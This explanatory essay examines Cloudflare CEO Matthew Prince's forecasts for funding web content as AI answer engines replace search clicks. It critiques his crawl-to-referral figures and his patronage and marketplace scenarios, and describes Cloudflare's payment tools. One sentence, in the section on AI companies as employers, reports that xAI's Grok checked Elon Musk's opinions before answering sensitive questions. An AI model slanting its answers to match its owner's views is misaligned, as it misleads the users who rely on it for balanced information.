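# Matthew Prince's scenarios for the web's future, including patronage by AI companies

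## How search traffic paid for the web, and why Prince says AI answers end that

Matthew Prince is the co-founder and chief executive of Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up the delivery of pages and filtering out attacks. He started the company in 2009 at Harvard Business School with Michelle Zatlyn, a classmate, and Lee Holloway, an engineer from his previous firm. According to *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (Brady, 2026), more than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare, and 80 percent of the top AI companies are its customers. It therefore sells to both AI companies and the sites they copy from. Prince studied English literature before law and business, and he and his wife own the local newspaper in Park City, Utah.

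Since early 2025 Prince has argued that AI services are ending the arrangement that paid for much of the writing and research on the web. People read a chatbot's answer without visiting the page it came from, so the page's author loses any income the visit would have brought. Prince thinks that either this work will stop, AI companies will hire the people who do it, or AI companies will buy it from them.

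### The exchange between Google and websites

Under the old arrangement, Google's crawler (a program that automatically fetches web pages) copied a site's pages for a search index. When a person typed a query, Google returned ten links, and the person had to click one to read much more than a title, which gave the site a visitor. *Content Independence Day* (2025), Prince's post on Cloudflare's blog, lists three things a site's owner could do with a visitor: show them advertising, sell them a subscription, or just enjoy being read. Plenty of people write on the web without earning anything from it, and they lose their reward too when readers stop arriving.

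Google also provided many of the tools that sites use to make money from visits. It bought DoubleClick and built AdSense, which help sites carry advertisements, and it bought Urchin and turned it into Google Analytics, which lets owners count their visitors. Google had a clear motive, since a search engine is worth little without pages worth finding. Prince therefore calls Google "the great patron of the Internet" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Cloudflare Founder and CEO Matthew Prince About Internet History*. He says there that the web was never free, because Google paid for it. In March 2026, in Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what’s next?*, recorded at the South by Southwest festival, he said Google had financed "the entire thing".

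Calling Google a patron is generous, because the money came from advertisers and subscribers, and Google sent the visitors who made that money possible. A patron also usually picks artists and pays them, whereas Google did not hire the reporters whose work it indexed. Prince's word does fit in one respect, because the people who made the content came to depend on a single company, whose way of rewarding them shaped what they made.

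Prince is scathing about the web that search traffic paid for. In a July 2025 Masters of Scale interview, *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet*, he describes publishers such as the Huffington Post and BuzzFeed testing several headlines on the same article to find the one that caused readers the most stress, because stress produced clicks. He says Google taught everyone to worship traffic, and Facebook and TikTok made the problem worse. He also concedes to Stratechery that payment by traffic never supported local news in the same way. "Traffic was always a poor proxy for value," he writes in the Cloudflare post, where he proposes rewarding content for how much it adds to knowledge instead. He thinks paying for the web through traffic is finished, and that the replacement could be better or much worse.

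### What an answer engine changes

An answer engine, such as a chatbot or an AI summary above search results, answers a question directly instead of listing links. Google moved toward being one in stages. It first added a box at the top of the results page that answered simple questions. Prince told Masters of Scale that this box made it about three times harder for a site to get a visitor from the same content, and that AI Overviews, the longer summaries written by a language model, later made it almost ten times harder.

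Prince does not blame readers for this. He thinks the direct answer is the better product for nearly everyone nearly all the time. On that view, people will not tire of summaries and go back to clicking. The damage is uneven. Someone who asks an answer engine for the best camera still has to buy it from a shop, so the shop survives, but the person who wrote the camera review gets nothing. At a June 2026 event in Cannes, covered in Axios' *As click behavior rapidly switches, open internet pays the price* (2026), he said of people using AI that "they're not clicking on the footnotes."

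Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reports that visits from Google to a group of news sites were 9 percent lower in March 2025 than in January, and 15 percent lower in April. Google was expanding AI Overviews in those months, though the timing alone does not prove the cause. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, cites research by the advertising-standards body IAB Tech Lab that puts the average loss from AI search summaries at 20 to 60 percent of a publisher's traffic. Losses on that scale could close a newspaper. The figures Prince usually quotes are in the thousands, but they measure something else.

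### Pages taken per visitor sent

Prince's preferred measure is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back to the sites. The measure came out of complaints from publishers. Prince told Digiday, in *The accidental guardian*, that he rolled his eyes when publishers first called him about AI and changed his mind only after he pulled the data.

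Prince says that ten years ago Google fetched two pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while in mid-2025 OpenAI fetched about 1,500. He divides 1,500 by two to conclude that a visitor from OpenAI is "750 times" harder to get than one from Google was ten years ago. By the same calculation, a visitor from Anthropic, which fetched 60,000 pages for each one it sent, is 30,000 times harder to get. Google's own increase from two pages to 18 makes its visitors nine times harder to get, which Prince rounds up to "almost 10".

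Prince first gave the ratios in an interview with Shontell (2025), *Can this tech billionaire save the media from an AI apocalypse?*. He repeated them in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published the transcript as *Bernard L. Schwartz Annual Lecture With Matthew Prince of Cloudflare*. Cloudflare's *Press Highlights 2025* (2025) dates the talk to April 25, 2025. He gave higher numbers on the television channel CNBC in May, according to PPC Land's explainer on the ratio, and that summer in a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. In March 2026 he gave only multiples (50 for Google, 3,500 for OpenAI, 65,000 for Anthropic), so the last row below doubles them to convert them to pages.

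| When Prince gave the figure | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 6 | 250 | 6,000 | Shontell |
| April 2025 | 6 | 250 | 6,000 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| May 2025 | 15 | 1,500 | not given | PPC Land |
| Summer 2025 | 18 | 1,500 | 60,000 | O’Reilly |
| Autumn 2025 | 18 | 1,500 | 40,000 | Digiday |
| March 2026 (implied) | 100 | 7,000 | 130,000 | Masters of Scale |

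Cloudflare's published measurements do not show the web collapsing in about a year, as the columns seem to. In the monthly series in Cloudflare's August 2025 post, OpenAI's figure was nearly flat, at 1,217 pages per visitor in January 2025 and 1,091 in July. Anthropic's improved by 87 percent, from 286,930 to 38,066, over the same months in which Prince's spoken figure for it rose tenfold. His summer numbers for the two AI companies roughly match the series, but those from February and April do not, probably because Cloudflare changed how or when it counted. PPC Land also noticed the mismatch and reports that Cloudflare has never published anything to reconcile the two sets.

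The Google figures are also inconsistent. Cloudflare found that Google crawled 3.8 pages for each visitor it sent in January 2025, 22.5 in April and 5.4 in July, so in the autumn Prince was still quoting a figure near the spring peak. In March 2026 he said that getting traffic from Google had been 20 times harder eighteen months earlier, but the 6 to 1 ratio he gave in February 2025 works out at three times. Later in 2026, PPC Land put Google at roughly five pages per referral, about a twentieth of what "50 times harder" implies.

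The gap between Google and the big AI companies appears in both sets of numbers. For July 2025, the published series has Google at 5, Perplexity (a search service built on language models) at 195, OpenAI at about 1,100 and Anthropic at 38,000. This gap is enough to support Prince's general point, but his claim that the exchange is rapidly getting worse needs better data than he has offered.

### What the ratio leaves out

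*The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, by Belson and Rhea, set out Cloudflare's method in mid-2025. For each company, Cloudflare divides the number of web page requests from the company's crawlers by the number of page requests in which the visitor's browser names the company's website as the source of the click. Browsers provide this information voluntarily, and the phone and computer apps for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, leave it out. Belson and Rhea believe other companies' apps do the same. Cloudflare doesn't count visits from these apps as referrals, so the published ratios are too high by an amount that it says it does not know.

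The top number combines different kinds of crawling. A company may fetch a page to train a model, to build a search index, or because a user has just asked about it. Cloudflare estimates that training made up about 80 percent of AI crawling in the year to July 2025, search 18 percent and live user requests 2 percent. Training crawlers cannot send visitors to the sites they crawl, which accounts for much of Anthropic's high ratio. When Prince first quoted a figure for the company, its chatbot could not search the web, as Shontell pointed out at the time. The ratio dropped steeply in the months after Anthropic added search with clickable sources in March 2025. Mistral, a French AI company, had a ratio of 0.1 in June 2025, meaning that it sent ten visitors for each page it took.

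A worse ratio of crawls to visitors does not show that visitors have become "harder" to get. Sites can still fairly complain about free copying, since they pay to serve each page and get no reader, whatever the crawler's purpose. But if a crawler began fetching every page of a site ten times a month instead of once, and sent as many visitors as before, the ratio would be ten times worse even though the site had lost no readers. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare itself has argued that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate re-fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit. Prince has a partial reply in Google's case, because he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google's rate of crawling had stayed the same for ten years while the visitors it sent declined. He has no such baseline for the AI companies, which never sent the visitors that the multiple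 makes them seem to have withheld.

### Automated requests overtake human ones

In November 2025 Cloudflare forecast that automated traffic would pass human traffic in the second half of 2027, and in March 2026 it moved the date to the first half of 2027. Automated traffic passed human traffic in May 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*, Prince posted on June 3 that automated systems made 57.4 percent of requests for web content across Cloudflare's network and people made 42.6 percent. Prince now expects a thousand automated requests for every human one within about five years, though he admits that all his earlier predictions on the subject were too slow.

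Prince does not expect human traffic to shrink. Machine traffic keeps growing, and one AI agent can open a great many pages to answer one question, so the crossover is weak evidence that sites have lost readers. It does show that bots account for a growing share of the requests websites handle. "Bots don't click on ads," Prince says, and they don't take out subscriptions either. If most of a site's requests come from bots, its costs grow with traffic but its income does not.

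### When Prince set out the three outcomes

Prince introduced the three outcomes at different times. A colleague told Digiday that Prince found his message at a conference in Munich in January 2025. In his February interview with Shontell, he described the collapse outcome, in which creators lose their income and stop producing, and an early version of the market outcome, in which independent creators are paid from AI companies' revenue. He had a marketplace in mind but few details. In April he made the collapse argument to the Council on Foreign Relations and said only that the business model had to change. In his Cloudflare post of July 1, he promised a marketplace. He did not mention AI companies employing the writers in any of these.

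Prince described the patronage outcome in the summer conversation with O'Reilly, where he imagined five big AI companies each employing the journalists and researchers they need, much as the Medici family kept artists in Renaissance Florence. By August 30, in an interview that PPC Land reported, he was presenting all three outcomes together. He went through them again with Stratechery in early September, and that month he warned of a "Black Mirror" future, after the dystopian television series, at a conference that Lichtenberg (2025) covered. In an interview that Tech Brew (2025) published on September 24, he weighed the second outcome against the third. At South by Southwest the following March, he combined the first two, saying that in a world with one or two AI companies, journalists and academics either get crushed or go to work for them.

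## Two outcomes Prince warns against: creators stop producing, or AI companies employ them

### How the collapse outcome would happen

Prince described the collapse outcome most fully in an interview with the journalist Fred Vogelstein, *Cloudflare's CEO wants to save the web from AI's oligarchs*, published in the newsletter Crazy Stupid Tech on August 30, 2025. In this scenario, an AI company copies an article and its model writes a derivative. Prince says 99 percent of the world would read the derivative and nobody would go back to the original. Without visitors, the publisher would run out of money and stop paying for new articles. Prince thinks the same would happen to researchers and academics.

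The argument applies less to academics, because universities and grant-makers pay them without counting page views. Writers whose readers pay them directly also seem less exposed, but they can still depend on other people's reporting. Ben Thompson, who writes the subscription newsletter Stratechery, pointed out to Prince that his daily updates open by quoting a journalist who gathered the news. If that journalist's employer closes, Thompson has less to analyse.

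Prince told Vogelstein that this outcome was "pretty unlikely" because people are creative, human work still has value, and robots will not replace everyone for a long time. Gizmodo's *Cloudflare CEO’s ‘Frighteningly Likely’ Forecast for How AI Will Ruin the Internet*, an account of Prince's interview with WIRED, adds that AI relies on what people write and cannot generate it afresh. Prince told Stratechery that when he posts about the subject on Twitter, many people reply that the world has drones and no longer needs journalists, but he thinks journalists are still needed.

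These are reasons to want the work to continue, but they don't establish who will pay for it. Thompson reminded Prince that many towns lost their local reporters even though they needed someone to watch city hall. Prince answered with one example, his own paper in Park City, which he said had turned out to be "a pretty good little business".

The best reason to doubt that creators will stop producing is that AI companies need their work. A chatbot that can't tell its users what happened yesterday is a worse product, so the companies have a reason to pay for news before the supply runs out. But each company would rather a competitor paid, because it could then copy the result. One way around this is to hire reporters and keep their work in-house, so the companies' need for news is also a reason to take the patronage outcome seriously.

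### What AI can now produce without human authors

The claim that AI cannot produce anything new has become harder to defend. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a model can start from known definitions, a computer can check many of the proofs, and the work requires no travel or interviews.

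This suggests a possibility missing from Prince's three outcomes. An AI company might get new knowledge from its own model instead of paying creators for it. The company would then control a source of knowledge without being anyone's patron. OpenAI published these manuscripts, but a company could as easily keep such results to itself.

News is harder for machines to produce, although AI agents already produce some of it. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. One American outlet, RuntimeWire, began publishing in 2026. Its founder, Ryan Merket, fed the software a transcript from the Black Hat security conference and had a published story about six minutes later, ahead of WIRED and the major newspapers, according to *AI-native newsrooms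 run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

That story began with a transcript, though. The software replaced the writer and the editor, but it still depended on someone having said something newsworthy in public. If software took over stories based on speeches, court rulings or company filings, reporters could lose work but readers might lose little. Finding out what a speaker left out requires someone to watch what happens and question people who would rather not answer, which is slow and expensive. It is the part of journalism that the collapse outcome most threatens, and in 2026 software still could not do most of it.

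There are a few signs that publishers will still pay for reporting. In August 2026 TIME (2026) announced "a significant investment" in covering AI and technology, and named two new senior correspondents, Naomi Nix from The Washington Post and Manisha Ganguly, an investigative journalist from The Guardian. Both already had jobs in journalism, so their moves are weak evidence about the total amount of reporting. Prince told Masters of Scale in March 2026 that people were creating new websites faster than at any time in the web's history. That counts against a theory of collapse, but a new website does not necessarily have a paid or human author.

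### AI companies as employers

In the patronage outcome, journalists and academics still eat, as Prince put it to Vogelstein, but a few AI companies employ all of them. Speaking to Stratechery, he imagined OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman setting up his own version of the Associated Press, the news agency whose reports other outlets republish. Altman might also buy Gartner, which sells technology research to businesses. In *Cloudflare CEO warns of a 'Black Mirror' outcome* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Prince also names Gartner's competitor Forrester.

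Prince's case that AI companies could employ journalists rests largely on cost. He told Stratechery that many journalists are out of work and that opening a set of news bureaus is "not that expensive". He also compared the idea to Scale AI, which was already paying people to sort and label the data that AI companies use for training. Prince sees patronage as only a few steps from this practice, since a company that pays people to prepare material for its models could also pay them to gather it.

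He expects about five such companies, divided by politics and nationality. One would be conservative, one liberal, one Chinese and one Indian. The Europeans would try to build their own, fail, and use the liberal American one. He doesn't explain why the market would split this way. Presumably he thinks people would choose an AI service that shares their outlook, as many now do with newspapers and television channels.

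The harm he describes falls more on readers than on writers. He calls the outcome "incredibly regressive" because the internet made knowledge available to nearly everyone, while a good AI system might cost thousands of dollars a year. At that price, even wealthy people would probably pick only one, and everything they learned would come from that company. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan partly supports the premise. According to *Chatbots* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), he said in October 2026 that chatbots could become a default source of factual answers within a decade, though he did not think it inevitable.

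But an AI company doesn't need to employ journalists to slant what its users learn, because its chatbot can slant information from articles written by anyone. According to Gizmodo, researchers found in July 2025 that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was checking Musk's opinions before it answered sensitive questions.

An AI company also could not keep ordinary news exclusive just by employing the journalists. Prince argues elsewhere in the Stratechery interview that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal are nearly interchangeable to a language model, because "the facts are the facts". If that is right, a story that OpenAI's reporters broke in the morning could be in its competitors' answers by the afternoon. A company could keep exclusive control only of material that it never publishes or that nobody else can collect.

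### How likely Prince thinks patronage is

Prince's estimate of how likely patronage was rose considerably within about two weeks. In early September 2025 he told Stratechery that it was "not inconceivable". According to Lichtenberg, he presented it at the Fortune conference that month as more likely than collapse. In the WIRED interview, which Cloudflare dates to September 16, he called it "frighteningly likely".

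He attached no probability to any of these statements. He also told Stratechery it was "inevitable" that publishers would block AI crawlers and create a market for their most distinctive work. By March 2026, when he spoke of a world with only one or two AI companies, he was "super optimistic" about the media. Together, these statements are hard to read as a forecast. He seems to use patronage mainly as a warning about what might happen if nobody builds the market he wants. Cloudflare sells tools for building that market.

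### The Medici comparison

Prince says the media could go back to the 1400s, when, as he tells it, five powerful families controlled all information. This simplifies the history. The Medici were bankers who dominated the politics of Florence for much of that century, but they competed as patrons of art with guilds, churches, religious brotherhoods and other banking families. The cloth merchants' guild, for example, held the 1401 competition for a set of bronze doors for the Baptistery. Courts in Milan and Mantua and the popes in Rome also wanted artists, and Leonardo da Vinci left Florence in the early 1480s to work for the ruler of Milan.

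Most Florentine painters ran their own workshops and took commissions, so they were closer to freelancers than to the employees Prince has in mind. An artist who fell out with one patron could look for another. A journalist would have some of that freedom if there were five AI companies, but almost none if there were only one or two, as in Prince's later version. The history therefore supports his wish for many buyers better than it supports his description of the fifteenth century.

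He is more convincing about motives. Gizmodo notes that the Medici used patronage to build political power. O'Reilly, who admires the art they paid for, asks whether anyone wants to return to a system that depended on "immense wealth inequality". Yet Medici money sometimes spread knowledge. Cosimo de' Medici paid for the library at the convent of San Marco in Florence, which opened to scholars in the 1440s. An AI company that employed researchers could likewise let everyone read their work, so the harm would depend partly on its terms.

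Google's indirect patronage left publishers owning their archives, so a publisher that lost Google traffic still had something to sell. Neil Vogel, the chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., told the Fortune conference that Google's share of his company's traffic had fallen from around 65 percent to the high 20s, and he called Google a "bad actor". But his company still had its 40 brands and had signed a deal with OpenAI. A creator employed by an AI company, however, would leave the archive and audience behind if dismissed.

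### What AI companies have bought and funded

In the clearest case of ownership so far, OpenAI announced on April 2, 2026, that it had bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business that John Coogan and Jordi Hays present for three hours every weekday. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report of a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show had expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), so the reported price was at least 20 times that. Everything-PR News' *TBPN Explained* (2026) still listed OpenAI as the owner in November.

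Some terms of the sale to OpenAI closely resemble patronage. TBPN was profitable and had no outside investors, but its advertising business was to wind down after the sale, which would leave it dependent on OpenAI's money. OpenAI promised that the hosts would choose their own guests and make their own editorial decisions (OpenAI, 2026). It also placed the show under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, and said it would use the team's marketing talent outside the program. Coogan said that because the show is live, "we don't need to run anything through anyone." Axios doubted whether executives from OpenAI's competitors would still come on. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had both been guests.

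Still, this is not much like Altman having his own Associated Press. OpenAI described the purchase as a way to help people understand AI and did not mention needing facts for ChatGPT. It bought an audience and two hosts whom people in the technology industry already trusted. In that respect, the deal is more like the Medici's use of art to improve their standing than the staff of captive reporters that Prince predicts. Companies outside AI also own media outlets. Axios mentions that the brokerage Robinhood launched one, Sherwood, in 2023.

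In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios's own expansion into four more American cities. This comes closer to Prince's scenario because the money pays for local reporting, although Axios remained an independent company. *Axios Partners With OpenAI to "Automate" Local Journalism* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how the relationship had changed by August 2026. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had embraced AI and told his journalists that they "don't have a choice". Prince imagined AI companies hiring large numbers of cheap reporters, but an AI company that can automate part of a reporter's job has less reason to hire them.

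AI companies do pay journalists to help train models. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features several, including one who has worked for Meta and compares AI to a car that runs on humans as fuel. Meta had also bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14 billion in June 2025, a few months before Prince made his comparison. For this kind of work, Prince seems to have been right that AI companies are moving toward employing creators. Training material also fits his fear of silos better than news does, because a company can keep it private and the public sees it only through the model's answers. But paying journalists to train models does not replace paying them to find out what happened at city hall.

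Licensing is separate from these deals, although people often discuss them together. A publisher that licenses its articles to an AI company keeps its staff and archive, and it can sell the same articles to others unless the contract is exclusive. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, lists many such agreements and the lawsuits that sometimes precede them. For example, the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal. On December 3, 2026, Future (2026), a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites, announced that it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI. The renewal suggests that OpenAI was not trying to replace Future's writers with its own.

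## The outcome Prince prefers: AI companies pay for content in a market

Big publishers already sell to big AI companies one contract at a time, as Future does with OpenAI, and Prince told Stratechery that most of the business would probably stay that way. He wants a market that also works for smaller publishers and AI companies, so that a small-town paper could sell its stories to any AI company and a start-up could afford to buy them. According to the Local News Initiative's *This tech CEO wants to save local news from the AI onslaught* (2025), only the largest news organisations have the clout to negotiate individual contracts, and the United States has about 9,000 local outlets.

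### From blocking to a price

AI companies have little reason to pay for pages their crawlers can copy for free, so Prince's market starts with blocking those crawlers. Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, Stephanie Cohen, also treats scarcity as the first requirement in The Rebooting Show's *A Spotify model for AI*. For years site owners could do little more than ask crawlers, in a file posted on the site, to stay away. TollBit, a start-up that tracks AI crawlers, told Vogelstein that crawlers ignored 3.3 percent of such requests at the end of 2024 and 13 percent by the end of March 2025.

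Cloudflare can refuse to send pages to AI crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking them by default on new customers' websites, according to EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping*. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that from September 15, 2026, Cloudflare would also block training crawlers from any page with advertisements unless the owner opted in.

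Prince told Stratechery that Cloudflare's 2025 blocks stopped crawlers that collect training material but not those that fetch pages for search and live answers. AI companies could therefore still use content for free in the way that most worried publishers.

Prince told Vogelstein that a block only has to make copying harder and riskier than buying. He points out that people can still pirate music but find it easier to pay for Spotify. The music industry faced 300 million young pirates, by his count, whereas publishers face a few thousand AI companies with money and known addresses. He adds that a company that gets around a block could be sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. That is less certain than he makes it sound, because in 2022 a federal appeals court found, in a case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that scraping public pages probably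 did not break that law.

Copyright may not help publishers much either. In *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, Mathew Ingram argues that copying pages to train a model should count as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. But fair use doesn't require a website to provide its pages. How a company gets its copies can also matter. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

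Thompson argued to Prince that if 45 percent of publishers hold out for payment, the other 55 percent can supply the AI companies and "just run the table". Ingram, who has spent decades writing about and for media companies, thinks it "wildly implausible" that publishers would cooperate even to save themselves. Cloudflare's default settings solve part of this problem, since thousands of sites can block the same crawler without coordinating. But the settings can't stop one publisher from undercutting another, so blocking creates a price mainly for content that AI companies can't get elsewhere.

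The last step of Prince's argument is that AI companies compete to buy that content. He says they need chips, researchers and content. He expects the first two to become commodities, because every chip shortage has ended in a glut and high salaries attract more researchers. If he is right, a company could stand out only by having content that its competitors lack.

### A shared pool or exclusive windows

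Prince compares this future to both Spotify and Netflix, but the two pay for content in different ways. Spotify pays the owners of music a share of its revenue, divided largely by how often people play their songs, and most of those songs are also on competing services. AI companies would pay into a similar shared pool for the web according to their size, and a start-up would get the same articles as OpenAI for much less money.

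Netflix wins subscribers with programmes they can't watch elsewhere. Prince's equivalent for AI companies is an exclusive window, which he compares to the way a film is released in cinemas, then on DVD, then on television. OpenAI might have an article to itself for a week before other AI companies could buy it.

These designs have opposite effects on competition. If every AI company draws on the same pool, none of them can use it to attract subscribers, so they don't compete over content as Prince predicts. Exclusive windows would make them compete, but a start-up would usually be outbid, and people whose chatbot lacked the rights would have to wait for the content. That delay is a milder form of the divided knowledge he fears under patronage. In March 2026 he told Masters of Scale that the deals could only be "semi-exclusive", because full exclusivity would cause antitrust problems. He did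 not say how many buyers that would allow.

Windows also suit films better than news. A film is still worth watching a week after it opens, and a summary is a poor substitute for it. One of Prince's examples is an exclusive interview with Taylor Swift, but her remarks would spread as fast as any other news. A window might work for a private data set or for reporters' notes. Prince thinks AI companies would pay "a fortune" for the notes if the reporters could protect their sources.

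### What a dollar per user would raise

Prince suggests that each AI company pay $1 a year into the shared pool for each of its monthly users. He told Stratechery that this would raise about $10 billion. That would require about ten billion monthly users across AI companies, which is more than the number of people alive.

In mid-2025, Google reported two billion monthly users for AI Overviews, its search summaries, and 450 million for its Gemini chatbot. Meta reported a billion for its assistant, and OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT. These total a little over four billion, even with the search summaries included. The total can exceed the number of people using AI, because a person who uses three services counts three times.

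| Monthly users counted | Pool at $1 a year each | Pool at $1 a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| 4 billion | $4 billion | $48 billion |
| 10 billion | $10 billion | $120 billion |

Prince may have meant a dollar a month, which would raise $10 billion a year from about 830 million users, but he said "per year" twice. He also called the proposal a straw man, so the exact rate matters less than whether AI companies could afford a useful sum. Raising $10 billion a year from a billion people would take $10 from each, or about 4 percent of the yearly price of a $20 monthly subscription. Most people use the free versions, so much of the money would have to come from advertising or other customers.

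Prince says $10 billion would replace all the advertising revenue of the web outside closed platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. That figure looks too low. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $30 billion in 2024 from advertisements placed on other companies' sites and apps. Publishers typically keep around two thirds of such revenue, which would be $20 billion from Google's network alone. Some of that went to apps, but other advertising networks and publishers' own ad sales would add to the total.

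Ingram doubts that AI companies would pay enough to change most publishers' businesses. At Prince's stated rate, payments for a billion users would replace about a twentieth of that $20 billion, so Ingram is right unless the rate is much higher.

### The Indianapolis traffic reporter

Prince gave Vogelstein an example of what one creator might earn. Someone in Indianapolis buys a fleet of drones and becomes the world's best reporter on Interstate 70 traffic. Prince supposes that a tenth of the city's nearly one million people pay an AI company $20 a month, which he calculates as $2 million a year. He thinks the company would pay the reporter $500,000 of that for exclusive reports.

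He has mixed up months and years. The 2020 census counted 887,642 people in Indianapolis, and a tenth of them paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.8 million a month, or $21.3 million a year. The reporter's fee would be a little over 2 percent of the revenue instead of a quarter, which seems to strengthen his case.

But people in Indianapolis would pay $20 a month for help with homework, recipes and computer code as well as news about Interstate 70, and the company has to pay for the computing. At $500,000 each, 42 such reporters would use up nearly all the subscription revenue from the city. The fee makes sense only if the traffic reports attract or keep enough customers. A subscription brings in $240 a year, so the company would need about 2,100 subscribers who would cancel or never sign up without the reports, before counting its other costs. That is possible, though free map apps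 already show drivers where the traffic is.

In this example, the two payment designs also produce very different sums. At a dollar per user per year, the same 89,000 subscribers would add $89,000 to the shared pool. That money would have to cover everything they learned from the web, yet it is less than a fifth of what Prince would pay one traffic reporter.

### Paying to fill the holes

Under either design, someone has to decide what each piece of content is worth. Prince told O'Reilly that AI models are like Swiss cheese, and that the people who fill the holes should get money and recognition. He regards a language model as a rough mathematical map of human knowledge that AI companies can use to find what is missing. In a 2025 letter, he and Zatlyn borrowed a Monty Python joke to imagine an AI company asking writers for more about the carrying capacity of unladen swallows because older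 subscribers kept asking about it.

He described to Vogelstein how the pricing might work. Each AI company would preview a new article, score it with its own algorithm, and offer the writer a price that did not depend on the article's length. He told Stratechery that the score should depend on how reputable and how novel the work is. Cloudflare would not be judging anyone's writing, because the AI companies would do the scoring.

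Such a market would pay nothing for the tenth rewrite of a story from Washington, and Prince would welcome that. He would rather The New York Times told people whether to stay in room 1427 or room 1429 of the Marriott Marquis. He also told Masters of Scale that his own paper in Park City might earn more in 2026 from licensing stories to AI companies than from digital advertising, because tourists ask chatbots about new restaurants. That is encouraging for local news, but he gave no amounts, and he regularly talks to the heads of AI companies, which few owners of local papers do.

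Prince's examples mix gaps in knowledge with things people want to know, and the two are not always the same. Plenty of tourists will ask about restaurants, but hardly anyone will ask about a water board's accounts until something has gone wrong, and by then it's too late to send a reporter to the meetings. An AI company that pays for what its subscribers ask about would leave that gap unfilled.

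Scoring for novelty also undervalues checking. A second reporter who confirms a story, or a scientist who repeats an experiment, adds few new facts but gives readers more reason to believe the original. An invented story, however, can be very novel. The reputation score is presumably meant to guard against this, but Prince has not explained how an algorithm would calculate it.

The writer Paul Ford, who quotes the letter in Ftrain's *Paywalls Victorious*, finds the idea "bleak". He says people write to gain some control over their lives and to meet others with the same interests, and that few want to make a chatbot smarter. He also points out that AI companies already buy material to fill gaps in their models, mostly from workers overseas at very low rates. An open market could spread those rates to more writers.

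Ford would rather small publications put up paywalls and have readers pay. He thinks AI companies that want the articles should email the publishers and license them. He would like small publishers to negotiate together, though he suspects they hate AI too much to do it well. His plan relies on scarcity as much as Prince's does, but a magazine with paying readers can survive even if no AI company makes an offer. Ford admits that a web full of paywalls is worse for readers, especially those who can't afford many subscriptions.

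### Why Reddit earned more than The New York Times

Prince's main evidence that AI companies pay for unique content is Reddit, which blocked crawlers, including Google's, and then sold access to Google and OpenAI. Prince told Stratechery that Reddit earned $120 million from these deals in 2024, seven times what The New York Times got for a similar amount of text. He thinks Reddit earned more because, unlike the Times, it has no substitute.

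The comparison is less reliable than it sounds because Prince says the two archives are the same size only "within an order of magnitude", so one could be almost ten times as large as the other. He measures size in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If Reddit supplied seven times as much text as the Times, it earned the same amount per token.

One-seventh of $120 million is about $17 million, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The number of buyers matters too. Reddit had two large customers, while the Times had one and was suing OpenAI and Microsoft. If Google and OpenAI paid Reddit about equally, each paid roughly $60 million, or around two and a half to three times what Amazon paid the Times. The contracts may also have covered different things, since Reddit sells a constant supply of new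 posts.

Uniqueness probably explains some of the remaining difference. But Reddit is an awkward model for a market meant to reward creators. Ford doubts that any of the money will reach the people who write the posts or the volunteers who moderate them.

### What Cloudflare had built by December 2026

Cloudflare launched its first payment system, Pay Per Crawl, as a private test in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) explains that a site's owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. A crawler that accepts the price gets the page, and the owner manages the payments through the payments company Stripe. EMARKETER lists Condé Nast, TIME, the Associated Press and Fortune among the first publishers to join. But Plagiarism Today's *Cloudflare Launches Tool to Monetize AI Crawlers* (2025) warned at the time that the system would probably fail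 if AI companies did not adopt it.

A year later Cloudflare started changing what it charged for. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an answer engine might cite a page thousands of times after one crawl, or never use a page that is crawled every day. The replacement, Pay Per Use, pays publishers when an AI company uses their content. Conroy names two buyers. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their work appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content. Both are far smaller than OpenAI or Google, and Conroy describes the project as an experiment.

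Pay Per Use entered beta testing on September 30, 2026. AI companies report how often they use each publisher's work, and Cloudflare handles the bills and payouts (Cloudflare, *Pay Per Use*, 2026). Publishers get paid for the uses that buyers report (Southern, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*, 2026). A buyer therefore has a reason to underreport, and a publisher can't see inside the model to check. Publishers could at least count crawls under the old system, because every crawl reached their site.

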